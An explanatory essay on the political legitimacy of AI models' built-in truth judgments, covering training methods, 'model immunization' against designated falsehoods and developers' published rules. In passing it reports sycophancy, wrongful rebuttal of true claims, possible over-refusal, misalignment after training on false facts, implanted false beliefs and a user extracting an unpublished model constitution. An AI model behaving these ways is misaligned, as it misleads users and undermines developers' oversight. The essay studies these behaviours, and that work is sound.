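# Who decides what AI models treat as false: the political legitimacy of built-in truth judgments

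## What is at stake when an AI model is trained to call a claim false?

Companies that build AI chatbots can train them to treat particular claims as false. Few people object when the claim is plainly false, but when informed people still dispute it, the developer is giving millions of users the same answer to an open question. People disagree about who should be allowed to make that choice and who should answer for it.

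One disputed claim is that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident in Wuhan. Scientists have argued about it since 2020. In 2023, several American intelligence agencies leaned towards an animal origin, while the FBI and the Department of Energy leaned towards a laboratory. A chatbot asked about the claim can assert it as fact, deny it and perhaps call it a conspiracy theory, set out the evidence and who holds which view, or refuse to answer and tell the user to look elsewhere. Real answers often blend these, for instance by describing the dispute and then calling one side more likely.

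Reporting the dispute may well be the safe choice for this claim, but it misleads where there is little to dispute. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more, and Gemini answered that both were bad and that each person must decide. Google quickly fixed that answer. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on political slant in AI models, cites the episode as a warning against neutrality at all costs.

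Refusal has become less common. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, put 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight leading models and found lower refusal rates than in a similar exercise in 2024. Seven of the eight responded to at least 73% of the prompts, and the models from xAI, Google and Meta responded to more than 90%. Alibaba's Qwen3 responded to fewer than 73%. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but the trend matters because a developer whose chatbot refuses less often has to decide more often what it will answer instead.

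### How developers make a language model

Because of how developers build a model, it does not contain a plain record of the facts that they can either leave alone or tamper with.

Developers first train a language model, the program inside a chatbot, on an enormous quantity of text, in a stage called pretraining. At each step the model guesses the next word, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. This happens billions of times. The model picks up grammar, style and a great deal of general knowledge, but its training score measures how well it predicts the text, including any false statements the text contains.

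*Truth Machines* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2023) traces what this meant for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. InstructGPT's training text included posts from the forum site Reddit and web pages that Reddit users had linked to, so it contained many communities' incompatible ideas of what is true. Word frequency also mattered a lot. In one experiment the paper cites, a model tended to answer "America" where the right answer was Namibia, a rarer word in its training data. The paper also describes a hypothetical model trained only on European texts from before 1500, which would place the Earth at the centre of the universe. The same applies to the virus claim over a shorter period. A model trained on newspapers from the spring of 2020 would learn of the laboratory theory mostly as a rumour that experts had dismissed, and one trained on newspapers from 2023 would learn of it as a live hypothesis.

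Developers then shape how the model answers, in a stage called post-training. In a common method, people pick the best of several answers to the same prompt, and software adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked 40 English-speaking workers to favour answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. The workers disagreed significantly, as Munn and colleagues note, which is to be expected of people with different schooling and backgrounds. At this stage developers can also add explicit rules about sensitive subjects or train the model to reject listed claims. One way to train it to reject claims is model immunization, which means fine-tuning it on a small share of labelled falsehoods paired with corrections.

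People can still shape a model's answers after training ends. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer gives the model before the user's message. Adding one line, such as an instruction to follow the World Health Organization on questions about disease, can change the answer about the virus for every user overnight, without retraining. Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which software searches the web and gives the model pages from which to compose an answer. Munn and colleagues objected in 2023 that a model had no way to check a claim against anything outside its training data. Retrieval has weakened that objection, since a chatbot can now draw on this morning's news. But the answer then depends on how people have set the search to rank pages and which publishers have chosen to let the software in.

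Developers may add filters that block some outputs, and a business that builds a product on a model can add further instructions and training. The user's history can matter too. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) explains that ChatGPT may remember where a person works and take that into account when the person asks how to vote. For this reason, before the 2026 American midterm elections, researchers at Princeton had 160 ChatGPT users put the same election questions to their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two people who ask about the same claim may therefore get different answers without knowing it.

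Outsiders can see little of this. None of the eight developers that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues examined had meaningfully disclosed its training data. Commercial secrecy is one reason, and security is another, because a full account of how a developer taught a model to withhold harmful material would help people get around the training. So when a model's answer denies the laboratory theory, a researcher can't easily tell whether the developer chose that answer, the raters happened to prefer it, or the training text favored it.

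So there is no untouched version of the model to go back to. A developer that does nothing about a disputed claim still ships a model with some tendency to assert or deny it. Some ways of shaping a model are still better than others. Anyone can test models against facts that no informed person disputes, such as the boiling point of water at sea level, and some models do better than others. Judging a model becomes difficult when a claim has no agreed answer.

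### Correct, legitimate, lawful

A *contested truth judgment* is a decision to treat a claim of fact as true or false although informed people or institutions still dispute it. For example, whether the death penalty deters murder is a question of fact, so an answer to it can be a contested truth judgment. A model that takes a side on whether the United States should keep the death penalty shows a political leaning, which is a different problem, because that question is about values. The definition doesn't settle who counts as informed, which people also dispute.

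A *designated falsehood* is a claim that a developer, fact-checker or government has listed as one a model should reject. Many designated falsehoods are false, but others are less clearly so, and the lists change. In February 2021, Facebook added the claim that the COVID-19 virus was man-made, which is closely related to the laboratory theory, to the list of falsehoods it removed from its platform. It took the claim off the list that May.

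*Speech governance* means setting and applying rules that shape what many people can say, hear or find. Governments have long done it. From 1949 until 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, though many people believe stations responded by avoiding controversy. Private companies also do it when they write the rules of a social network. People disagree about whether training a model also counts as speech governance.

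*Legitimacy* is the right to make decisions for others, which is different from making correct decisions. A jury that convicts an innocent person after a fair trial had the right to decide the case, while a mob that drags a man from his house has no right to judge him, even if he is guilty.

A model that denies the laboratory theory raises three separate questions: whether the denial is correct given the evidence, whether whoever built it in had the right to decide the matter for everyone who asks, and whether the law allows it. Any combination of answers is possible. Suppose a company's executives decide in private that the theory is false, and evidence later proves them right. Their judgment was correct and may well have been lawful, but a user can still object that nobody gave them the authority to make it. Or suppose a public panel hears evidence in the open, gives its reasons, invites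 appeals, and gets the answer wrong. Its error does not by itself show that it lacked the right to decide. A government might also force a company to adopt an accurate answer by means that the constitution forbids.

People often answer one of these questions with evidence that bears on another. A developer that responds to a complaint about its authority by publishing accuracy scores hasn't addressed the complaint. A critic makes the same mistake by showing that a company decided in secret and concluding that its answer must be false. Showing that a decision is legal answers only the third question.

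*AI's Political Architecture* separates accuracy from legitimacy in discussing the studies that Anthropic and OpenAI have published of their own models' political bias. In both studies, the company's own models graded the answers. The essay first questions whether the grades are accurate, because a slanted model may be unable to detect its own slant and because models' ratings often differ from those of ordinary Americans. It then argues that self-grading "fails the legitimacy test" even if the grades are accurate, since the public is unlikely to trust a company that grades its own work. Some accounts of legitimacy do give weight to expertise, so a good record of being right may count for something, though how much is a question for political theory.

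### How many people ask, and about what

A wrong or high-handed answer from one librarian affects a few readers, but a chatbot's can affect far more people. On 29 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week (Rocha, *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*, 2026). Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*. The two numbers can't simply be added together because they cover different periods and some people use both products.

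People often use ChatGPT to look things up. In an interview, OpenAI's Adam Fry estimated that ChatGPT receives roughly a fifth as many search-like queries as Google (Schwartz 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). OpenAI's data show that one in five consumer messages seeks information (Southern 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). Requests for practical advice make up another 28.1% (Rijo 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*), and many of these also depend on facts.

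The most detailed evidence on what people discuss with AI models comes from Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that American adults shared with researchers between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the most common of 28 subjects. It was the main topic of 10.2% of conversations, and a broader count that includes emotional support reached 22%. Politics, government or law came up in 7.8%. Just over half of those concerned the user's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, and 43% concerned society at large, so about one conversation in thirty was about public affairs. Over the year, 47% of the people in the study had at least one political conversation.

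That last figure is much higher than the survey estimate reported in *AI's Political Architecture* that one in five Americans ask ChatGPT about politics. The gap probably comes from what each study counted. The survey covers Americans in general, including those who never use a chatbot, while the Rutgers panel consists of ChatGPT users, and a question about a tax form counts as political in that study. Panel members also volunteered, so they may not be typical of ChatGPT users.

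The Rutgers researchers also looked at how people respond to political answers. Only 19% of political conversations contained any reaction to an answer. Users asked for evidence in 0.22% of them and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. In 80% of the cases where users disputed an answer, they asserted a view they already held. Conversation logs don't record checks that users make elsewhere, so the true rate of checking is likely to be higher. Even so, these numbers give little reason to expect that users will catch a bad answer on their own.

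### Two fears

For some people, the main danger is that models will spread errors on a large scale. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the programming site Stack Overflow banned answers written with it because many were wrong but looked plausible. Munn and colleagues feared that models would carry popular myths into essays, legal reports and journalism. Models have improved much since then, but people now ask them far more questions, especially about health, where a false claim about a drug can injure someone. On this view, a developer that knows a claim is false and still lets its model repeat it shares the blame for the consequences, so training the model to reject the claim is ordinary care, like correcting an encyclopedia.

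Others worry more about the harm that correction can do. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept that some safeguards are necessary, but they warn that models which filter out particular perspectives risk "creating and entrenching orthodoxies", meaning unstated limits on acceptable debate. A mistake in post-training can reach every user of a model at once, in private conversations that no competitor reads, whereas a newspaper's rivals can see its errors and will readily point them out. If developers had trained their models in 2020 to call the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory false, users would have had no sign that intelligence agencies would later disagree about it.

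Both fears arise because a few suppliers reach a huge audience with little checking, so evidence of scale does not favour either one. It would help more to know how often the people who decide what counts as false are wrong, and how quickly they correct their mistakes. Competition matters too. *AI's Political Architecture* describes two possible markets, a healthy one in which models offer different, informed political views and one that a few billionaires control. The healthy market requires that users can see how models differ and are willing to switch.

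The essay advises that a model lay out the main positions where the evidence is mixed or values conflict, and state a conclusion where the evidence is overwhelming. Many people on both sides could accept this. A chatbot would then describe the dispute over the virus but say outright that the Earth is not flat. Someone still has to sort the claims, though, and the essay concedes that deciding when evidence has settled a question is "enormously difficult". It recommends that each company show how it decides, rather than having a body of experts decide for every model. People who fear falsehoods more may find that too weak, because a company could explain its process fully and still make bad decisions.

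## How is a model trained to reject designated falsehoods?

Model immunization starts with a list of falsehoods that the developer wants a model to reject. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*. They argue, by analogy with vaccination, that a small, controlled exposure to falsehoods teaches a model to reject them and others like them. They published a first version in May 2025 and a revision with larger experiments in January 2026. Both test small open models, which anyone can download and alter, rather than a commercial chatbot.

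### From fact-check to training example

The work begins with claims that fact-checkers have already judged. For the revision, Raza and colleagues took political claims from LIAR, a public dataset of rulings by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, and kept those rated "false" or "pants on fire", the site's two harshest ratings. Health claims came from collections of COVID-19 myths and from the site Health Feedback, and science claims came from Snopes and the news agency AFP. Journalists at PolitiFact had already chosen which statements to check and how to rate them, and the researchers chose to trust PolitiFact and to leave out its middle ratings.

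Some of the false claims in such a dataset are mundane. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, also use PolitiFact rulings, and their false claims include "Connecticut's take on slot machines is 25 cents on the dollar." A change in the state's gambling terms could make it true. The false claims also come more from one party than the other. In the part of LIAR analysed in *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025), 1,299 of 2,107 Republican claims are rated false, against 633 of 1,440 Democratic ones. A list drawn from those false claims would contain about two Republican claims for every Democratic one. The reason could be what the politicians said, which statements PolitiFact picked or how it rated them.

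Developers may also use a language model to generate more falsehoods, so that the list includes variants that fact-checkers haven't assessed. The developer's own reviewers then have to judge whether these are false.

All the false claims then go into a separate store, which Raza and colleagues call a quarantine, so that none enters the ordinary training text unlabelled. Reviewers check each entry, and a log records its source. The 2025 version suggests that an ethics review board supervise the process but doesn't specify who would appoint it. The researchers would mainly include discredited, high-risk myths and admit ambiguous or value-laden topics only with "careful human oversight". The reviewers would therefore make any contested truth judgments. In March 2021, when Facebook was removing posts that called the COVID-19 virus man-made, a reviewer might well have approved that claim for the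 quarantine as a settled falsehood.

Each claim then needs a correction, which the researchers derived from the fact-checkers' explanations. During training the model learns to produce the correction in response to the claim, so whoever words the correction also sets the tone of the answer. In an example from the 2025 version, the researchers asked a model whether COVID-19 vaccines implant microchips. Before training, its answer was that some people worry about this but that evidence is limited. After training, its answer was no, and that the idea is a debunked conspiracy theory. The second answer is plainly better, but the same change of tone in an answer about the laboratory theory would replace a fair account of a dispute with a denial.

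The developer next decides how much of the fine-tuning data the false claims should make up. Raza and colleagues recommend 5–10%, based on test scores, with ordinary true material making up the rest. Training each model took them about two hours on a single graphics processor, so a campaign group or a ministry could train a downloaded model to reject its own list of claims as easily as a large company could.

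Before release, the developer tests the model on unfamiliar misinformation, on ordinary questions and for fairness, and repeats the training if the results fall short. The developer chooses the tests and the pass mark. After release, staff watch for new false narratives and add them in further rounds of training, or "boosters". The plan includes a public channel for reporting errors, but withdrawing a claim is harder than adding one. Facebook could delete the man-made claim from its list, but a model's weights contain no such entry. The developer would have to return to an earlier copy of the model and repeat the training without the claim, or train the current model to stop rejecting it.

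Raza and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as misinformation is "sometimes contested". They say they do not resolve the problem and that it needs continuing deliberation.

### What the experiments found

For the 2025 version, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, on 500 false statements with refutations. On 100 prompts designed to elicit misconceptions, its share of truthful answers rose from about 60% to 78%. On 100 ordinary trivia questions, its accuracy fell from 85% to 84%. The researchers also trained the model on some truthful answers, so the false statements may not explain the whole gain.

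In the more substantial revision, the researchers fine-tuned four models with between 3.8 and 8 billion weights (Phi-3-mini, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct) on a mixture of 1,611 false claims and 30,609 true question-answer pairs. They then used two main tests. The average score on TruthfulQA, a public set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. On the other test, which used 200 false claims that were not in the training data, the models rejected an average of 45.8% before immunization and 76.0% afterwards.

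The researchers also varied the dose for Mistral-7B-Instruct. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, to check whether the training damaged the model's general knowledge. The 2026 project page for *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* gives these results and marks 5% as the recommended dose:

| False claims in the training data | TruthfulQA score (%) | False claims rejected (%) | MMLU score (%) |
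|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (before training) | 42.3 | 47.5 | 58.4 |
| 2% | 47.8 | 64.5 | 58.2 |
| 5% | 55.8 | 79.0 | 57.9 |
| 10% | 57.2 | 83.5 | 57.1 |
| 20% | 56.8 | 85.0 | 55.2 |

A 5% dose is enough to produce most of the benefit, and it lowers the model's MMLU score by half a point. A 20% dose lowers the score by 3.2 points compared with the untrained version. The researchers also mention a 1.9-point loss, which is the difference between the 10% and 20% doses.

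In another experiment, Raza and colleagues trained a model on health claims alone. The model then rejected 84.2% of unfamiliar false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. They take this as evidence that a model learns general patterns of misinformation as well as particular claims. The result is hard to interpret because they don't name the model or report how many of the false political claims it rejected before training. The health training would have added little if the model already rejected half of them.

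The paper has other unexplained details. The appendix describes 1,847 false claims, 236 more than the 1,611 in the main experiment. Even if the larger number includes the 200 test claims, 36 remain unexplained. The appendix also mentions a 1% dose for which the table has no result. The recommended dose refers to tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes, but the 1,611 claims are 5% of the training examples. Because examples differ in length, their share of the tokens may not be 5%. Three of the four models improved by exactly 31.5 points on the rejection test, which means that each rejected 63 more of the 200 claims. That may be coincidence, but it is a good reason for other researchers to repeat the experiment.

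### Rejecting what is true

A more serious flaw in the rejection test is that every claim in it is false, so a model that replied "that is false" to everything would score 100%. The other tests only partly guard against this, because a model can choose the right option in an MMLU question and still contradict a user who states the same fact. The training mixture might even encourage the habit. Its false material consists of claims followed by rebuttals, while its true material consists of questions followed by answers, so a model could learn to rebut any bare assertion.

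Something like this already happens in commercial models. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, asked Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13. It answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The researchers attribute such failures to accidental patterns in post-training data, where certain wording happens to appear with a certain kind of reply. They also built software to find prompts that provoke wrongful rebuttals, and judged 75 of the resulting answers from each model. The failure rate was 52% for Haiku 4.5, 9% for the larger Opus 4.5 and 85% for Tülu 3, an open model. Ordinary users would see far lower rates because the software searched for prompts that cause failures, and developers have since released newer models. A developer who tested only false claims would have missed this problem.

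The language patterns that immunization targets add to the worry. The project page lists six that make misinformation persuasive, including hedged assertion ("Some experts believe...") and false balance ("While most scientists say X, others argue Y"). People describing real disputes also write this way. An honest account of the evidence on the laboratory theory, for example, would have to say that some agencies lean one way and some the other. If immunization teaches a model to distrust this style, it could make the model worse at reporting disagreement, even about claims that nobody had listed as false. Raza and colleagues warn that a model trained heavily on health myths might decline to discuss vaccines at all, but their tests don't measure this kind of over-refusal.

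A better test would use both true and false claims. AlDahoul and Zaki did this with PolitiFact claims, measuring how much more strongly a model rejects the false ones than the true ones. Ordinary post-training widened this gap in all six model families they examined. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, it grew from 0.85 to 1.27 on their statistical scale. Immunization would be worthwhile only if it widened the gap more than ordinary post-training does.

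They also attached invented profiles to the claims, changing only the person's job. After post-training with Tülu 3's published recipe, two models became slightly more likely to doubt a claim from, say, a line cook than the same claim from an executive. The effect was smaller than one percentage point, and none of the seven commercial models they tested showed it. But in the model they studied most closely, it appeared during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and immunization uses the same kind of training.

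### Does a label keep a false claim out?

One objection to immunization is that a model might absorb the falsehoods. Raza and colleagues reply that the labels and corrections prevent this. The closest evidence comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers deliberately implanted false claims in models to see how firmly they took hold. Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, is another way to build a truth judgment into a model. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that all treat a claim as true, and the developer trains the target model on them as if they were ordinary text. For each claim, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

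The researchers then put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another run, they also pointed out which parts were false. The notices weakened the model's belief in absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. Yet when the researchers showed the model such a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, it easily identified the contents as false. They stopped the model from adopting the claims only by changing the format of the training data. They trained it on chats that began with an instruction to pretend the false claims were true, and when they later removed the instruction, the model no longer repeated the claims.

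The experiment undercuts the assurance that a label is enough, but it doesn't show that immunization backfires. In the documents, the notice preceded long passages asserting the claim, and training taught the model to predict those passages, whereas immunization teaches it to produce the correction. The correction probably accounts for most of immunization's effect, and a prudent developer would avoid training the model to predict the wording of the false claim.

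Slocum and colleagues also tested how fully a model treats an implanted claim like something it learned in the normal way, which they call belief depth. The term needn't imply that the model has a mind. After they implanted the false claim that cakes bake best at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), the model used the wrong temperature when they asked it to write software for an oven. Most claims, apart from some of the absurd ones, survived four rounds of argument with another model that pointed out contradictions. Telling a model to reason for longer made almost no difference, and it changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

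The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements using the model's internal activity. The classifiers caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events. Claims that informed people dispute are usually plausible too, so one side of a live controversy would probably be easier for a developer to implant, and harder for outsiders to detect, than the claim that the Earth is flat.

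Auditors might still find signs of the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after training on synthetic documents, including one trained to accept that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban they had rejected. The training left detectable traces in the model's internal activity. Mixing in unrelated text made the traces fainter but also affected how well the model learned the false claim. To use this method, an auditor would need access to the weights from both before and after training, which few companies grant.

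### Training against what a model has already learned

Models learn from pretraining that the Earth is round, so training one to reject a flat Earth requires little change. But a list of designated falsehoods can also contradict what the model learned, because the list is wrong or the facts have changed. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that training a model on such a list can do damage well beyond the subject in question.

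Researchers fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They then asked it unrelated questions and measured the share of answers that grading software classed as misaligned, meaning roughly deceitful or harmful. That share was 4% after training on mildly wrong mathematics and over 60% after training on the most absurd mathematics. The model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but in multiple-choice tests it still assigned higher probability to the right ones. The researchers suspect that this mismatch causes the misbehaviour.

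They also changed single facts from recent news, which is closer to what a developer does in an update. Some training sets instructed the model to assert the false version of an event, while others described a coherent world in which that version was true. The coherent descriptions produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, apparently because they displaced the true version more completely. Standard filters for harmful content flagged at most 2.2% of either kind of data, so a developer would have had little warning.

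The evidence for the cause is so far only a strong correlation, and these models were trained solely on the altered material, whereas immunization mixes false claims with ordinary examples. It is uncertain whether that dilution removes the problem. Earlier research that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite found that dilution can hide such misbehaviour from general tests without eliminating it. They also point out that a model can't distinguish a true update from a false one if both contradict its earlier training, so a developer can't avoid the risk just by being right. A detailed, one-sided story is safer in this respect than a bare instruction, but it is also the method that makes a mistaken judgment hardest to correct.

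### Instructions and trusted sources

A developer can avoid much of this by writing the judgment into the system prompt instead of changing the weights. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. Models that argued for a theory increased belief in it. When the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. With such an instruction, the developer doesn't have to list false claims, but the model relies on whatever its training has led it to treat as accurate.

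Other prompts do contain a list of false claims. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes a prompt template for use while a news event is still developing. The template includes a list of claims, limited to those with a published debunking, and the prompt's author is supposed to cover claims from across the political spectrum. It also has separate markers for open questions, such as a suspect's motive or the origin of a weapon, so that the model does not sound certain about an active investigation. Immunization, which uses false claims and corrections, has no equivalent of this "unresolved" category, which would suit the laboratory theory.

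Prompts are easy to change, and their effects are shallow. Slocum and colleagues had a model write 20 prompts asserting each false claim and kept the most convincing one. The prompted models used the claim in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. A persistent user may therefore argue a model out of its instructions, which is a problem when the developer is trying to keep it from repeating a dangerous myth but useful when the developer turns out to be wrong.

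The developer can instead choose which sources a model should trust, such as PolitiFact or the World Health Organization, and leave the judgment of each claim to them. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) compares the verdicts of 15 models with 18 years of PolitiFact's rulings on its six-point scale. Reasoning and web search were not enough for reliable results, and the models needed a curated database. The researchers built that database from summaries of PolitiFact's articles and also used PolitiFact's verdicts as the answer key. The experiment therefore shows how faithfully a model can pass on a fact-checker's judgment, but not whether that judgment is right.

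If nobody curates the sources, the model's selection can be politically slanted. For *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation* (2025), Proma, Pate and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to identify credible sources on political claims and then write rebuttals. The models struggled to base their answers on real news sources and tended to cite left-leaning ones. The versions tested dated from early 2025 or before, and search tools have improved since.

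### Human preferences and political slant

Most of a chatbot's truth judgments come from training in which people compare answers, not from any list. Developers commonly use those comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, and then adjust the chatbot to earn higher scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Thousands of small preferences together shape what the chatbot tends to say about the laboratory theory, though no rater ever decides it. The resulting tendency can work against correcting falsehoods. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that if raters favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model will score agreement above correction even when the user is wrong.

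A reward model trained on facts instead of raters' preferences can still favour one political side. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets: facts from Wikipedia, school science, everyday facts and TruthfulQA. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was strong on labour unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on the death penalty and taxation.

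To look for an explanation of the lean, the researchers removed political content from the data. It made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and the lean remained without it. They also checked whether right-leaning statements were worded like false ones, for example with more negations. Similar wording could explain the result on the everyday facts but not on the other three datasets.

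The finding supports neither the claim that the facts favour the left nor the claim that the datasets are biased. Many of the paired statements express values, so a model trained on facts has no correct score to give them. GPT-3.5 wrote the statements and may have made one side's sound more like a textbook. The researchers also tested only the reward models. They did not use them to train a chatbot and see whether its answers moved left.

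Later research has mostly studied post-training as a whole, so the effect of training for truthfulness is hard to isolate. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that all three open model families tested moved left between the base and instruction-following versions. In *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (2025), Neuman, Coleman and colleagues also found that fine-tuning generally increased a liberal lean. They attribute the lean to a mixture of training text, raters' preferences, academic ethics and caution about harmful answers, and they object to calling every such difference a bias. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites newer measurements in which the lean persists but is smaller than early tests suggested.

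Researchers also dispute the role of the training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that models' political behaviour correlates strongly with the text they learned from. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), fine-tuning changed models' scores on a well-known political quiz, but it made no particular difference whether the fine-tuning data was political. The quiz may be a poor measure, since scores also changed with the phrasing of the prompt. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models get some of their values from the base models on which developers build them, which might help explain what Fulay and colleagues could not. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that post-training made Llama 3.1 8B give neutral answers but left partisan patterns intact inside the model,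 so a model could pass a test of political slant while the source of the slant remains.

No one has yet shown whether immunization shifts a model's politics. Raza and colleagues include fairness among the checks a developer should run before release, but none of their three results tables includes a measure of political slant. Many more of LIAR's false claims come from Republicans than from Democrats, which is a reason to test for a shift. A researcher could immunize one copy of a model with LIAR's existing mix of false claims and another with equal numbers from each party, then compare how often each copy rejects true statements by Republicans and by Democrats.

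## Who now decides what models treat as false?

The company that trains a commercial chatbot employs most of the people who decide what the chatbot treats as false. In the United States, no outside body has to approve their choices about disputed facts, though federal agencies now attach neutrality conditions to the models they buy. In China, the government sets the limits and checks public chatbots before release.

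### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes written rules for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a model should answer factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, from reliable sources and emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. On topics with several perspectives, it should describe the significant ones and give each attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". On moral questions it should normally take no side, though it should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. It may explain that a theory has no evidence behind it, but it shouldn't try to talk the user out of believing it.

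OpenAI's rules on objectivity don't define a reliable source, and how widely scientists accept a claim can differ from how strong the evidence is. In the spring of 2020, few prominent scientists accepted the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but there was little direct evidence either way. A model would have dismissed the theory if it judged by scientists' acceptance, but called the question open if it judged by the evidence. OpenAI also ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. That ranking is sensible for trivia, but it doesn't help a model with a claim that nobody can yet confirm or refute.

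OpenAI's business customers can also change what its models say, because truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that a customer or user can override with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user who asks for its view gets a flat "No", perhaps without knowing about the instruction. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception, but the company enforces them against the customer and doesn't want the model itself to "police the truth".

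OpenAI makes a stronger promise for ChatGPT. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats the company's commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products. That would rule out a secret instruction to deny the laboratory theory, but not a slant introduced unintentionally in training.

Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec. Dozens have written parts of it, and a group from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI doesn't name the members of that group or explain what happens when they disagree, although it reports that they reach consensus surprisingly often. The public can send comments, and some of these have led to changes. OpenAI admits that its models don't fully follow the document, which usually describes behaviour the company hopes to achieve within about three months.

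OpenAI announces its changes, but sometimes very briefly. On 18 August 2026 it revised its guidance on "false or unsupported premises", meaning questions that take something untrue or unproven for granted. A model has to judge that a premise is false before it can correct it, so this guidance directly concerns contested truth judgments. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the change in half a sentence, and readers must compare the two versions of the guidance to learn what changed.

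### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic calls its model specification a constitution, and published an earlier, much shorter one in 2023. In late 2025, Richard Weiss persuaded the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce the current one, a long document about the model's values, before the company had published it. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. Willison (2026) recounts the episode in *Claude's new constitution* and notes that Anthropic published the full text on 21 January 2026. For about two months, users could read the model's main rules only in a leaked copy.

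The new text separates disputed questions from settled ones roughly as OpenAI's does. Under it, Claude should generally keep its opinions to itself where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like the answer. Claude still has to decide which people count as informed and when evidence is clear.

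OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people to read, whereas Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document directly in training, to generate example text and to rank answers. An edit to a passage about evidence could therefore change how later models answer, though nobody can predict the effect from the wording alone. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic promises to disclose, for example in the technical reports it issues with new models, where Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended.

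Askell is the document's main author. Anthropic also thanks fifteen outside reviewers by name. Willison noticed that two of them are Catholic clergy: a pastor with a computer science degree and a bishop trained in moral theology. The reviewers could comment, but Anthropic chose them and decided what to do with their advice.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI have published less about how their models should treat disputed facts. In its guidelines for the Gemini app, Google tells the model to avoid factual errors that could seriously harm someone, including medical information that conflicts with established scientific or medical consensus. Consensus is easier to look up than the strength of the evidence, but a model that relies on it follows expert bodies even when they are mistaken or slow. Until June 2020, for instance, the World Health Organization did not recommend that the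 general public wear masks against COVID-19.

Meta had detailed rules that it did not publish. In August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz obtained an internal document of more than 200 pages that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved. It allowed Meta's chatbot to write false statements, even about living public figures, if the chatbot added that the statements were untrue. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed some passages about children after Horwitz asked about them.

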